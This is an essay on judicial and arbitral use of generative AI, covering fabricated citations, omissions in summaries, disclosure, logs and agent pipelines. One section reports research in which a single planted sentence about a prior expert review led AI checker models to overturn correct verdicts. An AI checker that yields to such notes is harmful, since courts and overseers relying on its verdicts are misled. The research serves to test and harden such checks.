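Neals had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but only orally. The ban was easy to apply because nobody had to decide whether a task was clerical. It still failed, because nobody in chambers noticed the breach until outsiders found the errors. He has since put the ban in writing, so staff can no longer claim they didn't know about it, but this does little to help chambers detect another breach.

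ChatGPT may have made no difference to the result. The second opinion reached the same result, but this is only weak evidence, because a judge who has already ruled one way in public isn't deciding the question afresh.

The Mississippi case was more serious. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and colleges. Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk working on the order had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket.

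Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in its text. It also relied on sworn statements from four people who aren't in the record and may not exist.

Two days later, the state's lawyers pointed out the errors. Wingate replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version that had the original date. When the state asked him to restore the first version to the record, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical". He explained in his letter that he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result.

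That description doesn't fit the usual legal meaning of "clerical." A sworn statement is evidence, and a judge who relies on one is finding facts. A mistyped docket number, by contrast, would not have affected anyone's case. The episode shows how easily people can use "clerical" to describe how a mistake happened instead of what kind of work went wrong.

Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and his staff print out each cited case and attach it. In October 2026, a federal appeals court canceled his later order blocking the law again and sent the case to a different judge. The majority cited both the invented material and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, so AI wasn't the only reason. The court imposed no sanction and didn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

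According to Robinson, even the corrected order cited a case that doesn't exist, and the news outlet Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025. The majority also called itself "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached the original order to a later filing, because the public docket no longer contained it. Wingate wrote in his letter that the clerk's office keeps a copy.

Both judges blamed the release of an unreviewed draft. Their letters, dated a day apart, describe the mistake in nearly identical sentences, so they probably shouldn't count as two independent accounts. If the explanation is right, normal review would have caught the invented cases. But checking every citation in a draft wouldn't reveal that the draft had omitted a real document.

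### Cases from other countries

A British tax judge disclosed his use of AI without being asked, unlike the two American judges. A group of taxpayers wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over documents in a dispute worth about £15 million. McNall (2025) granted part of the request in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, then told the parties that he had used AI to help produce the decision. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes it as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind.

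McNall had mainly used AI to summarize the documents, apparently with the private version of Microsoft's Copilot that the judiciary provides. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked that they were accurate, and did no legal research with the tool. He thought the application suited this approach because the parties had argued it entirely in writing and he didn't have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth. He said that the judgment, meaning the weighing of the arguments and the framing of the order, was "entirely mine".

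This is a careful use of AI and an unusually candid account of it. But McNall vouches only for the accuracy of the summaries, not their completeness, and the decision doesn't reproduce the summaries. The parties could tell if the decision ignored one of their written arguments, but not if a summary had made a strong argument look weak by reducing it to half a sentence.

The dispute itself shows how people catch omissions. McNall ordered HMRC to search its files again partly because the taxpayers held eight documents for 2002 that HMRC's list left out. The taxpayers could prove the omission because they could compare the list with their own copies. A party who never sees a judge's AI summary can't check it against the file in the same way.

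Colombia's Constitutional Court has ruled on a judge's use of a chatbot. In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. He ruled for the child, and his judgment included several questions he had put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. In one, he asked whether the law exempted autistic children from such fees, and ChatGPT replied that it did.

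In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found that the judge hadn't violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he used the chatbot. It said that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning, that judges should be open about using it and check its answers, and that the judiciary's governing council should issue guidelines.

The ruling makes the order of events decisive, much as West Virginia's ethics opinion does. The Cartagena judgment gave its legal grounds first and presented ChatGPT's answers as further support, which fits the judge's account. But a judge can put the grounds first in a judgment even if the chatbot supplied the idea. Without a record of when the judge questioned the chatbot, a reviewing court mostly has to rely on the judge's own account of the order.

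The question about fees was also close to the one the judge had to decide. A task-based rule might call it legal research. An effect-based rule would forbid the answer unless the judge had already decided.

A South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile payments. Adding up the payments is clerical, since anyone with the same records can check the total, but matching them to debts sometimes requires judgment. Suppose a bakery owes a supplier for an oven and an older bill, and sends $30,000 without saying which debt it is paying. If ChatGPT counts the money toward the oven, it has in effect made a finding of fact that could be worth $30,000 to one side. A judge could keep the task clerical by telling the tool to match only payments that carry an invoice number and to list the rest for the judge to decide.

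The Quebec judgment with nonexistent citations, which the press reported in March 2026, looks more like the American cases.

### What false citations leave undetected

False material in a published ruling exposed the problem in New Jersey, Mississippi and Quebec. A summary that steers the judge leaves no such evidence. If Neals's intern had asked ChatGPT for the strongest points against dismissal and received only real cases, accurately quoted, the intern would still have broken the same rule. The research might also have influenced the opinion more, since nobody would have had a reason to withdraw the opinion. The company's lawyers could have argued that it overlooked some cases, but that argument would not have stood out because losing lawyers nearly always make it.

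Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI affects decisions, because they mostly reflect how often tools invent things and people fail to check. If future tools invent fewer cases, the number of scandals will probably fall even if judges rely on AI much more. Suppose judges write 10,000 rulings with AI in a year, 50 contain an invented case, and slanted summaries change the outcome in another 100. If a better model cut the 50 to five, the problem would look nearly solved, but slanted summaries would still change 100 outcomes.

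The remedies that courts adopted after these cases have the same bias. Printing every cited decision is a good way to catch invented ones, but it would not reveal that the draft in the oven case left out the salesperson's note, because only cited material gets printed.

Signs of AI in the writing don't help much either. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* discusses how to identify possible AI use in opinions and court papers, but such signs show at most that a model wrote some of the words. McNall's summaries, for example, could have shaped his thinking even if none of their wording appeared in the decision.

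### Telling the parties

Disclosure would at least let the parties know that AI was used, so they could ask about it. The US federal courts don't require it. Their interim guidance recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

The main objection to disclosure is that it invites appeals. A losing party who reads that the judge used AI has a new argument, and even a hopeless appeal costs the other side money and delays the result. In a $90,000 dispute over an oven, the supplier might pay the bakery to avoid an appeal. Disclosure could also damage trust in courts. Amy Cyphert, a law professor who worked on the judges' interviews, told Axios that AI could undermine public confidence in a judiciary that people already trust less than they ever have (*May (A)I approach the bench?*, 2026).

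The objection has some force, but it is weaker than it looks. Appeals courts already presume that judges think for themselves, and they have upheld judgments copied almost entirely from one side. Few would overturn a ruling just because the judge disclosed an AI summary, and after one or two test cases most lawyers would stop appealing on that ground. Undisclosed use can also come to light, as it did with Neals and Wingate, who ended up explaining themselves to a senator. That damaged confidence much more than a sentence disclosing AI use in the original opinion would have.

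Fear of appeals makes voluntary disclosure unreliable. A judge who discloses AI use takes a risk that a silent colleague avoids, so judges whose use would be hardest to justify have the least reason to disclose it. Requiring all judges to disclose would remove that disadvantage, but a judge who ignored the requirement would probably never be caught.

What judges disclose matters as much as whether they do. If every ruling ends with a standard line such as "The court used AI to summarize documents," readers will soon skip it, and it wouldn't tell the bakery's lawyer that the phone call is missing from the summary. The judge could instead send both sides the summary a week before the hearing and allow each side one page to point out omissions and mistakes. The bakery's lawyer would then see that the call was missing and could tell the judge in a single sentence before the decision.

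This would also answer the complaint that won the stockyard firms their case in 1938, that they never had a chance to respond to the findings prepared for the Secretary. But lawyers would argue about the summary as well as the case, and people without lawyers might not notice what it left out. Judges may also feel that it exposes their private preparation. That worry is reasonable for a judge's own notes or provisional views, but much less so for a supposedly neutral description of documents both sides already have.

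### Keeping logs

A usage log records what a judge or staff member asked, what the tool replied, and when. Unlike disclosure, it doesn't depend on anyone's candor or memory. A log would have shown when the Cartagena judge put his questions to ChatGPT. It could also have shown whether the 15 judges who gave inconsistent answers in the American survey used AI, and for what.

A log that stores the tool's full answers is much more useful than one that records only the task, such as "summarized case file", because someone can check a stored summary against the file for omissions, even years later. A court could also have someone compare a random sample of summaries with the documents each month and count the omissions, without looking at who won or which judge was involved. The court would then have a rough measure of omissions, which can't be detected by looking for false citations.

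Judges have good reasons to dislike logs. A losing party could present a judge's passing question as evidence of bias. Since the last of the *Morgan* cases, American courts have also strongly resisted inquiries into how a judge reached a decision. Courts could meet most of this concern by keeping logs confidential and letting an independent reviewer open a particular judge's entries only on strong evidence of wrongdoing. But the parties would then get little direct benefit, because the evidence they need to have a log opened would be in the log itself.

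People who know the file can correct a shared summary before the ruling, and a log lets the court check whether judges are sharing what they should. Neither measure covers a tool that the court doesn't control, such as an intern's personal ChatGPT account.

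## Setting limits for AI agents that handle a case file

A judge who uses a chatbot usually makes one request at a time and sees each answer before making the next. An AI agent asked to prepare a case from a file sorts the documents, builds a chronology, summarizes the evidence, lists the issues and drafts a decision, mostly without stopping for the judge to see each result. Each step relies largely on the results of earlier ones.

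Suppose an agent first sorts the six documents in the oven file and labels the salesperson's note "internal correspondence, low relevance." It builds the chronology from the other five, so nothing appears between delivery and the letter of complaint on day 30. It bases the summary on the chronology, and the list of issues on the summary. The first issue is "Did the bakery give notice within 14 days?", and in the draft the agent answers no.

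Courts would allow most of these steps. Sorting documents looks very clerical, the English pilots include chronologies and summaries, and few rules clearly forbid a list of issues. Only the draft raises an obvious question about delegated judgment, but by then the sorting has nearly determined the outcome. A ban based on effect, like Quebec's, could in principle cover the whole sequence, but someone would have to notice the effect before applying it.

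Checking the outputs against each other wouldn't reveal the missing phone call, because the draft, the summary and the chronology all omit it for the same reason. Their agreement would be some evidence that nothing was missing if three people had each read the file and written one of them separately, but it is very weak evidence when a single agent produced all three.

A well-designed agent could reopen the original documents at every step, and a good current model might well notice the phone call. But a rule that lists permitted tasks doesn't specify whether the agent reads the file or only the summary when drafting, and in this example that difference could decide who wins.

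### An AI clerk in American state courts

The company Learned Hand sells courts a tool that covers several of these steps. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, wants every judge and staff attorney to have the tool. Learned Hand (2025) announced that the Michigan Supreme Court signed a contract in August 2025, after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases. By March 2026 the company counted courts in 10 states as users.

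Los Angeles County's contract is worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys mainly use the tool to research the law, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often release before a hearing. This practice is a safeguard because the lawyers can challenge a tentative ruling before it becomes final.

Klapper responds to worries about accuracy mainly by saying that users can check the output. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), the software compares every sentence of a generated order with its cited sources. This check, like printing out every cited case, catches invented material but not omissions such as the salesperson's note.

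Klapper also argues that courts can test a machine for bias much more easily than a person. That is true, but the company hasn't published the results of its own tests. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argues for a secure test environment that the judiciary controls, where courts could test for bias themselves.

Riverside County has a smaller agreement, worth $10,000. Seven attorneys have access, and the court doesn't use the tool for tentative rulings. In emails about where it might help in criminal cases, the court suggested "things with the largest paper records", such as death penalty petitions and parole revocations. The tool would save the most time on those files. But judges are also least able to read them in full, so a summary is most likely to replace reading the file in the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

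### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs private proceedings in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator, instead of a judge, settle their dispute. Its AI arbitrator handles construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labeled examples, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*.

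The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The AI summarizes the case and its key issues and builds a timeline. The parties can comment on these.
3. The AI prepares summaries of the issues for the human arbitrator to edit. It then analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
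4. The AI drafts an award, and the arbitrator revises and issues it.

The AAA emphasizes that the tool is not an autonomous agent, which seems right because it follows a fixed order of steps. But those steps still add up as an agent's would.

The first half of this process is better than anything in the court rules. If the bakery's case went through it, the bakery's lawyer would see a timeline that left out the phone call and could point out the omission before anyone analyzed the issues.

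The second half is weaker because the parties never see the AI's analysis or the draft award. Those documents contain most of the judgment, including whether the phone call counts and which engineer to believe. The stockyard firms won their case in 1938 on a similar complaint, but here the parties have agreed to the process.

The arbitrator approves the work in stages, which should catch some errors early. But an arbitrator who has already edited the issues and commented on the analysis must partly go back on that work to reject the draft based on it, so the last approval could become a formality even if the earlier ones were careful.

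There is little evidence yet on whether this happens. Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026) reports that the tool hadn't produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The AAA's page cites early results of 20% to 25% faster decisions and cost savings of at least 35%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) includes a higher estimate of the time saved, with cases falling from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a cut of 40% to 50%. Data on how often arbitrators change the outcome in the AI's draft would be more useful.

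England may soon test a similar range of tasks in criminal cases. Scottish Legal News reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to trial AI that analyzes case material, researches the law and identifies Crown Court cases that are ready for trial. New York's judicial ethics committee would not let even a court's own lawyers declare a case ready. Flagging a case for a judge to review delegates less judgment than declaring it ready, but cases the tool doesn't flag may wait longer.

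### How an early note can change a later verdict

When people can't read every file, a natural solution is to have a second AI system check the first. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a false remark can mislead such a checker. Their "judge" is an AI model that decides whether another AI agent completed a task, such as moving a database or fixing a program. Before deciding, it can open files, query the database and run code.

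The researchers had four models judge each piece of work three times and took the majority verdict. Then they repeated the process with one added sentence stating, without evidence, that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. In one example, the model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, as it had without the added sentence, but gave the work a failing verdict.

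The note led models to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In 67% to 75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the model gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. Both Claude models reversed themselves somewhat more often after longer investigations, so telling them to look harder probably wouldn't fix the problem.

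Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but the note then corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Requiring the model to cite specific evidence for each part of its verdict barely helped, leaving harmful reversals at 16%. This suggests that requiring citations may not be enough to make an AI checker reliable.

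An agent that prepares a case file writes notes of this kind for itself. If its sorting step records "notice late, claim probably fails," the drafting step may follow that conclusion even though it can open the salesperson's note. The effect might be smaller than in the main experiment. Notes attributed to an earlier AI judge had less influence than those attributed to an expert, and notes in the middle of the record had about half the influence of notes in the instructions. Both kinds of note still changed some verdicts.

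A note worded as a claim that a problem existed had far more effect than a note worded as a request that the model check for it. Courts could therefore require an agent's early steps to pass on questions, such as "Did the bakery complain before day 14?", and not conclusions. This would take almost no effort, and a court can enforce it by restricting the format in which one step reports to the next.

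None of the tasks in the experiment involved law, and stronger models have come out since. But the more capable of the four models weren't consistently harder to mislead. Legal answers are also rarely as easy to verify as a row count, and Brown and colleagues suspect that models give way more easily when a task is hard to verify, though they didn't measure this directly.

Past decisions can influence an agent in much the same way. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 65 refund requests and similar claims that were close calls under the written policy. They showed the model each one alongside three past cases that were near-copies of it. Switching only the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points. In a separate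 run, where the three cases were near-copies of a different request, the same switch changed the approval rate by only 9 points.

Treating like cases alike is a large part of fairness, so some influence from earlier decisions is welcome. But when an agent works through a large batch of similar appeals and adds its own decisions to the collection it searches, a mistake in the tenth can lead to mistakes in close cases among the next few hundred.

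### An illustration with 400 appeals

Small errors accumulate across steps. Suppose a tribunal gives an agent 400 appeals from people who were refused a benefit. The agent handles each file in five steps, and each step has a 1% chance of losing a decisive document.

If the steps fail independently, the chance that a file gets through all five intact is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. The other 4.9% of files, about 20 appeals, reach the judge without a decisive document. Each step, at 99% reliability, would probably pass if tested alone.

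Now suppose staff fully review a random tenth of the files, or 40 of the 400. If they never miss an omission, they will find about two of the 20 affected files, and the other 18 will go through. There is also about a 13% chance that the sample contains no affected files, which might lead the tribunal to conclude that the agent is safe. Even if reviewers find exactly two, the true omission rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%.

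Independence is a strong assumption. Perhaps the agent struggles with handwritten pages, so the same four files fail at every step and the other 396 are fine. With a 1% failure rate at each step, the total can be anywhere from four files, if the failures overlap completely, to 20, if they never do. Testing each step separately can't show how much the failures overlap, so the tribunal would have to follow documents through the whole process.

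A better model would lose far fewer decisive documents, but sampling would be less likely to reveal the remaining losses. If each step lost a decisive document 0.1% of the time, about two appeals in 400 would be affected, and a review of 40 files would find no affected appeals about 82% of the time.

A lost document doesn't always change the result. A good lawyer will bring up the missing medical letter at the hearing, but an appellant without a lawyer may assume that the judge has read it. The harm would probably fall mostly on people who represent themselves.

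Software can check all 400 appeals, not just a sample, at almost no cost. Comparing the documents in each file with those the agent opened catches a letter that the agent never read. A list of the documents that the draft never cites at least draws attention to a letter that the agent read and then ignored.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

Most limits on AI in legal decisions are stated but not enforced. They specify what people may not do, but they don't make it difficult or impossible to do.

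California's Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets strict limits for arbitrators. It bars them from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI and from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). The AAA opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the arbitrator clause would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable".

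The AAA may find that prediction too gloomy, since it could argue that an arbitrator who reviews and edits everything has delegated nothing. But choosing and analyzing the issues are surely part of deciding a case, so even a ban on delegating "any part" depends on how people classify these intermediate steps. The state's rule for lawyers sounds looser. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes it as prohibiting them from "fully handing over core legal work".

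A breach would also be hard to prove. Bloomberg Government describes LaPaglia v. Valve, in which a man accused his arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation. A Canadian court has set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* calls that decision apparently novel and asks how anyone could spot such reliance without an obvious sign like an invented case.

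Companies' own rules for legal uses are also mostly stated rather than technically enforced. Klapper told KFI that no technology company should make consequential decisions for the public. The AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, verify AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use. The AAA can enforce one part of this guidance by letting only a human issue an award in its system. This ensures that someone approves the draft, but it can't ensure that they have thought about it.

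The contract for the Los Angeles pilot permits more than the court says it is doing. The court told CalMatters that it tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided, but the contract allows tests on live cases. The contract also covers two kinds of criminal motion, those that seek to exclude evidence and those that challenge a conviction, although Wu reports that the court limits the pilot to certain civil motions for now. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs a committee on court technology and is testing the tool, learned only recently that its use could extend beyond civil cases. Court leaders may well keep to the current limits, but they could expand the tool's use without signing a new agreement.

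The table compares six ways to set a limit on an agent, using the 400 appeals for the cost of approvals.

| Limit | What it controls | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task names in a policy | What people believe they may ask for | Almost nothing | "Prepare this file" includes every task at once |
| Technical permissions | Which data the agent can reach and what it can do | Setup and maintenance | They can't distinguish a fair summary from a slanted one |
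| Approval where choices are made | Which documents and issues go forward | About 67 hours, at two five-minute approvals per file | Reviewers approve without checking |
| Source links and lists of omitted material | Whether a reader can check what is there and see what is missing | Reading time that grows with the file | A long list buries the one document that matters |
| Logs sorted by what was asked | Whether a court can find delegation afterward | Storage, privacy protection and reviewers' time | The log records the request but not the agent's own choices |
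| A sample of cases decided without AI | Whether a court can see outcomes shift | Slower decisions in the sample | Small shifts need far more cases than most courts have |

Technical permissions are the strongest limit on any action a computer can recognize. The English judiciary requires AI tools to have web access disabled, so judges don't have to remember a rule against searching for outside facts. A court could also let an agent read a case file but not enter orders, contact the parties or delete anything.

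Permissions can also enforce the order of work. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) sets out ten phases for using AI on appeals. In the first, the judge reviews the briefs and record, does some research and chooses a direction without any AI. In the second, the AI prepares a neutral memo with no conclusions. Following this plan is currently voluntary, but software could keep the memo locked until the judge saved a provisional view. A judge in a hurry could type "undecided", so the lock would guarantee only that the judge entered something.

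Separate approvals require a person to sign off on steps the agent would otherwise complete alone. The two most important steps to approve are the choice of documents and the choice of issues. Approving all five steps in each of the 400 appeals would take about 167 hours at five minutes per approval, and the other three steps involve less judgment. The main risk is that people click through, as the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment mostly did.

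A court could measure how often reviewers catch omissions by occasionally giving them a mock file with a known omission. If only three reviewers in ten notice it, the approval step offers little protection, whatever the policy requires.

Lists of omitted material work very well for the oven file. The agent would report that its summary cites five of the six documents, and the judge would open the sixth. In a file of 900 documents, a list of 700 uncited ones is useless, and an AI-made selection from that list would bring back the original problem. The parties could solve much of this by each naming the ten documents they consider most important. Software would then check that the summary cites all 20, and the judge would read any it missed.

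When agents replace chatbots, logs need to record the agent's own actions, such as its search for the word "notice" or its decision to mark a document as unimportant. The researchers in Pakistan could sort chatbot conversations by how much the judge had delegated because judges typed what they wanted. A judge who types only "prepare this appeal" to an agent reveals almost nothing about how much they have delegated.

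A comparison sample can show whether AI use changes who wins, which the other limits can't. The court would randomly assign some cases to judges working without AI and compare the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the success rate from 50% to 55%, it would need about 1,600 cases in each group. If 20 of the 400 appeals lose a decisive document and five of those appeals fail as a result, the success rate falls by only 1.25 percentage points, and the court would need about 25,000 cases per group. So the sample can reveal a strong bias toward one side, especially if many courts pool their results, but it will miss scattered omissions.

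A tribunal with 400 appeals would probably get the most benefit for its resources by running the document check on every file and letting the parties correct the timeline. Both steps happen before the decision, and neither relies on the judge to notice what is missing.

### The case for letting AI decide openly

All these limits assume that a person should decide every case. An alternative is to let AI openly decide some low-value disputes, if both sides consent and the loser can appeal to a person.

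Suppose the bakery's next dispute is over a $900 mixer. Hiring a lawyer wouldn't make sense for either side, and a judge might not reach the case for a year. An AI system could read both sides' documents, decide the case, publish its reasons the same day and tell the parties exactly what determined the outcome. A judge would hear any appeal from scratch.

The strongest argument for open delegation is honesty. If a judge spends two minutes on an agent's draft before signing it, the agent has in effect decided the case, but the parties believe the judge did. Under open delegation, they know the agent is deciding. Nobody has to work out whether summarizing counts as judging, or search for hidden reliance on the agent, because the arrangement openly allows that reliance. It would also free judges to read the files in harder cases.

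American law leaves some room for agreements to let AI decide disputes. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 broadly tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, asked in Bloomberg Government whether that would include an agreement to let AI decide, but she doubts that courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on. David Horton, another law professor, thinks a state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal act. California's law may therefore face a challenge, perhaps from companies willing to consent to AI arbitration.

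Consent is the weakest part of the case. Two construction firms can negotiate as equals, but consumers and workers often agree to arbitration in a standard contract they can't change. The AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, and lawyers for workers already consider employment arbitration tilted toward employers. Consent would mean much more if people gave it after the dispute arose and had an ordinary hearing as a real option. Fewer people would then agree, perhaps very few given the AI arbitrator's slow start.

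Companies with many disputes may also learn how to win. The AAA sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator to show legal teams how an arbitrator might analyze their case before they file it. A supplier with 200 disputes a year could learn which arguments work best, while the baker would be using the simulator for the first time. Giving both sides free access would help, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of experience.

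The right of appeal would also need new rules. US courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or exceeding the arbitrator's powers, and Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. A meaningful appeal would let a person decide the case afresh. That person should form a view before reading the AI's decision, which may otherwise anchor their judgment. If a tenth of the losing parties in 1,000 cases appealed, judges would decide 100 cases instead of 1,000.

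Whether a claim is "low-value" also depends on who is involved. A $900 claim is minor to an equipment supplier, but it can be a month's rent to a tenant. A better rule would consider what the loss means to the people involved as well as the amount.

The system could send close cases to a person even without an appeal. Yao and colleagues identified borderline requests by having the model decide each one four times and keeping those with mixed results. A court could run the mixer dispute several times, with the parties' documents in a different order each time, and give it to a judge if the answers differed. This would cost very little and keep the AI from deciding cases where its answer is nearly random. It wouldn't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, so the court would still need people to decide a random sample of the cases in which the model's answers all matched.
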